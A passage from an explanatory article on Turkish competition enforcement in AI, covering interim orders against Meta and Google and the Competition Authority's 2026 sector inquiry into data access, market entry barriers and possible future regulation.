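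The Meta order helps rival AI companies reach users, while the Google order helps the news publishers whose work goes into the AI answers. Rival chatbots are part of the Google investigation, but the Board has not given them interim protection there.

### The inquiry into the AI sector

On 7 April, the Turkish Competition Authority also announced a broader inquiry into the whole AI ecosystem, including data, computing power and platforms (*Competition Authority Launched Sector Inquiry on AI*, 2026). The Authority uses a sector inquiry to learn how a market works and where competition might fail, without accusing any company of breaking the law.

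Mondaq's *Turkish Competition Authority Launches Sector Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence* lists several of the Authority's concerns, including barriers to new companies, users' difficulty switching, and access to data. Data access connects the inquiry to the Google case because news articles are among the data that AI companies want. The inquiry's findings could help the Board decide whether Google's access to publishers' pages gives it an unfair advantage over other chatbot providers.

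The Authority expects to use the findings to design policy and possible new ways to intervene. This could eventually lead to general rules for AI companies, similar to the British system, in which the regulator can impose duties on a powerful company without first proving an abuse. Under Article 6, the Board must prove abuse in each case.
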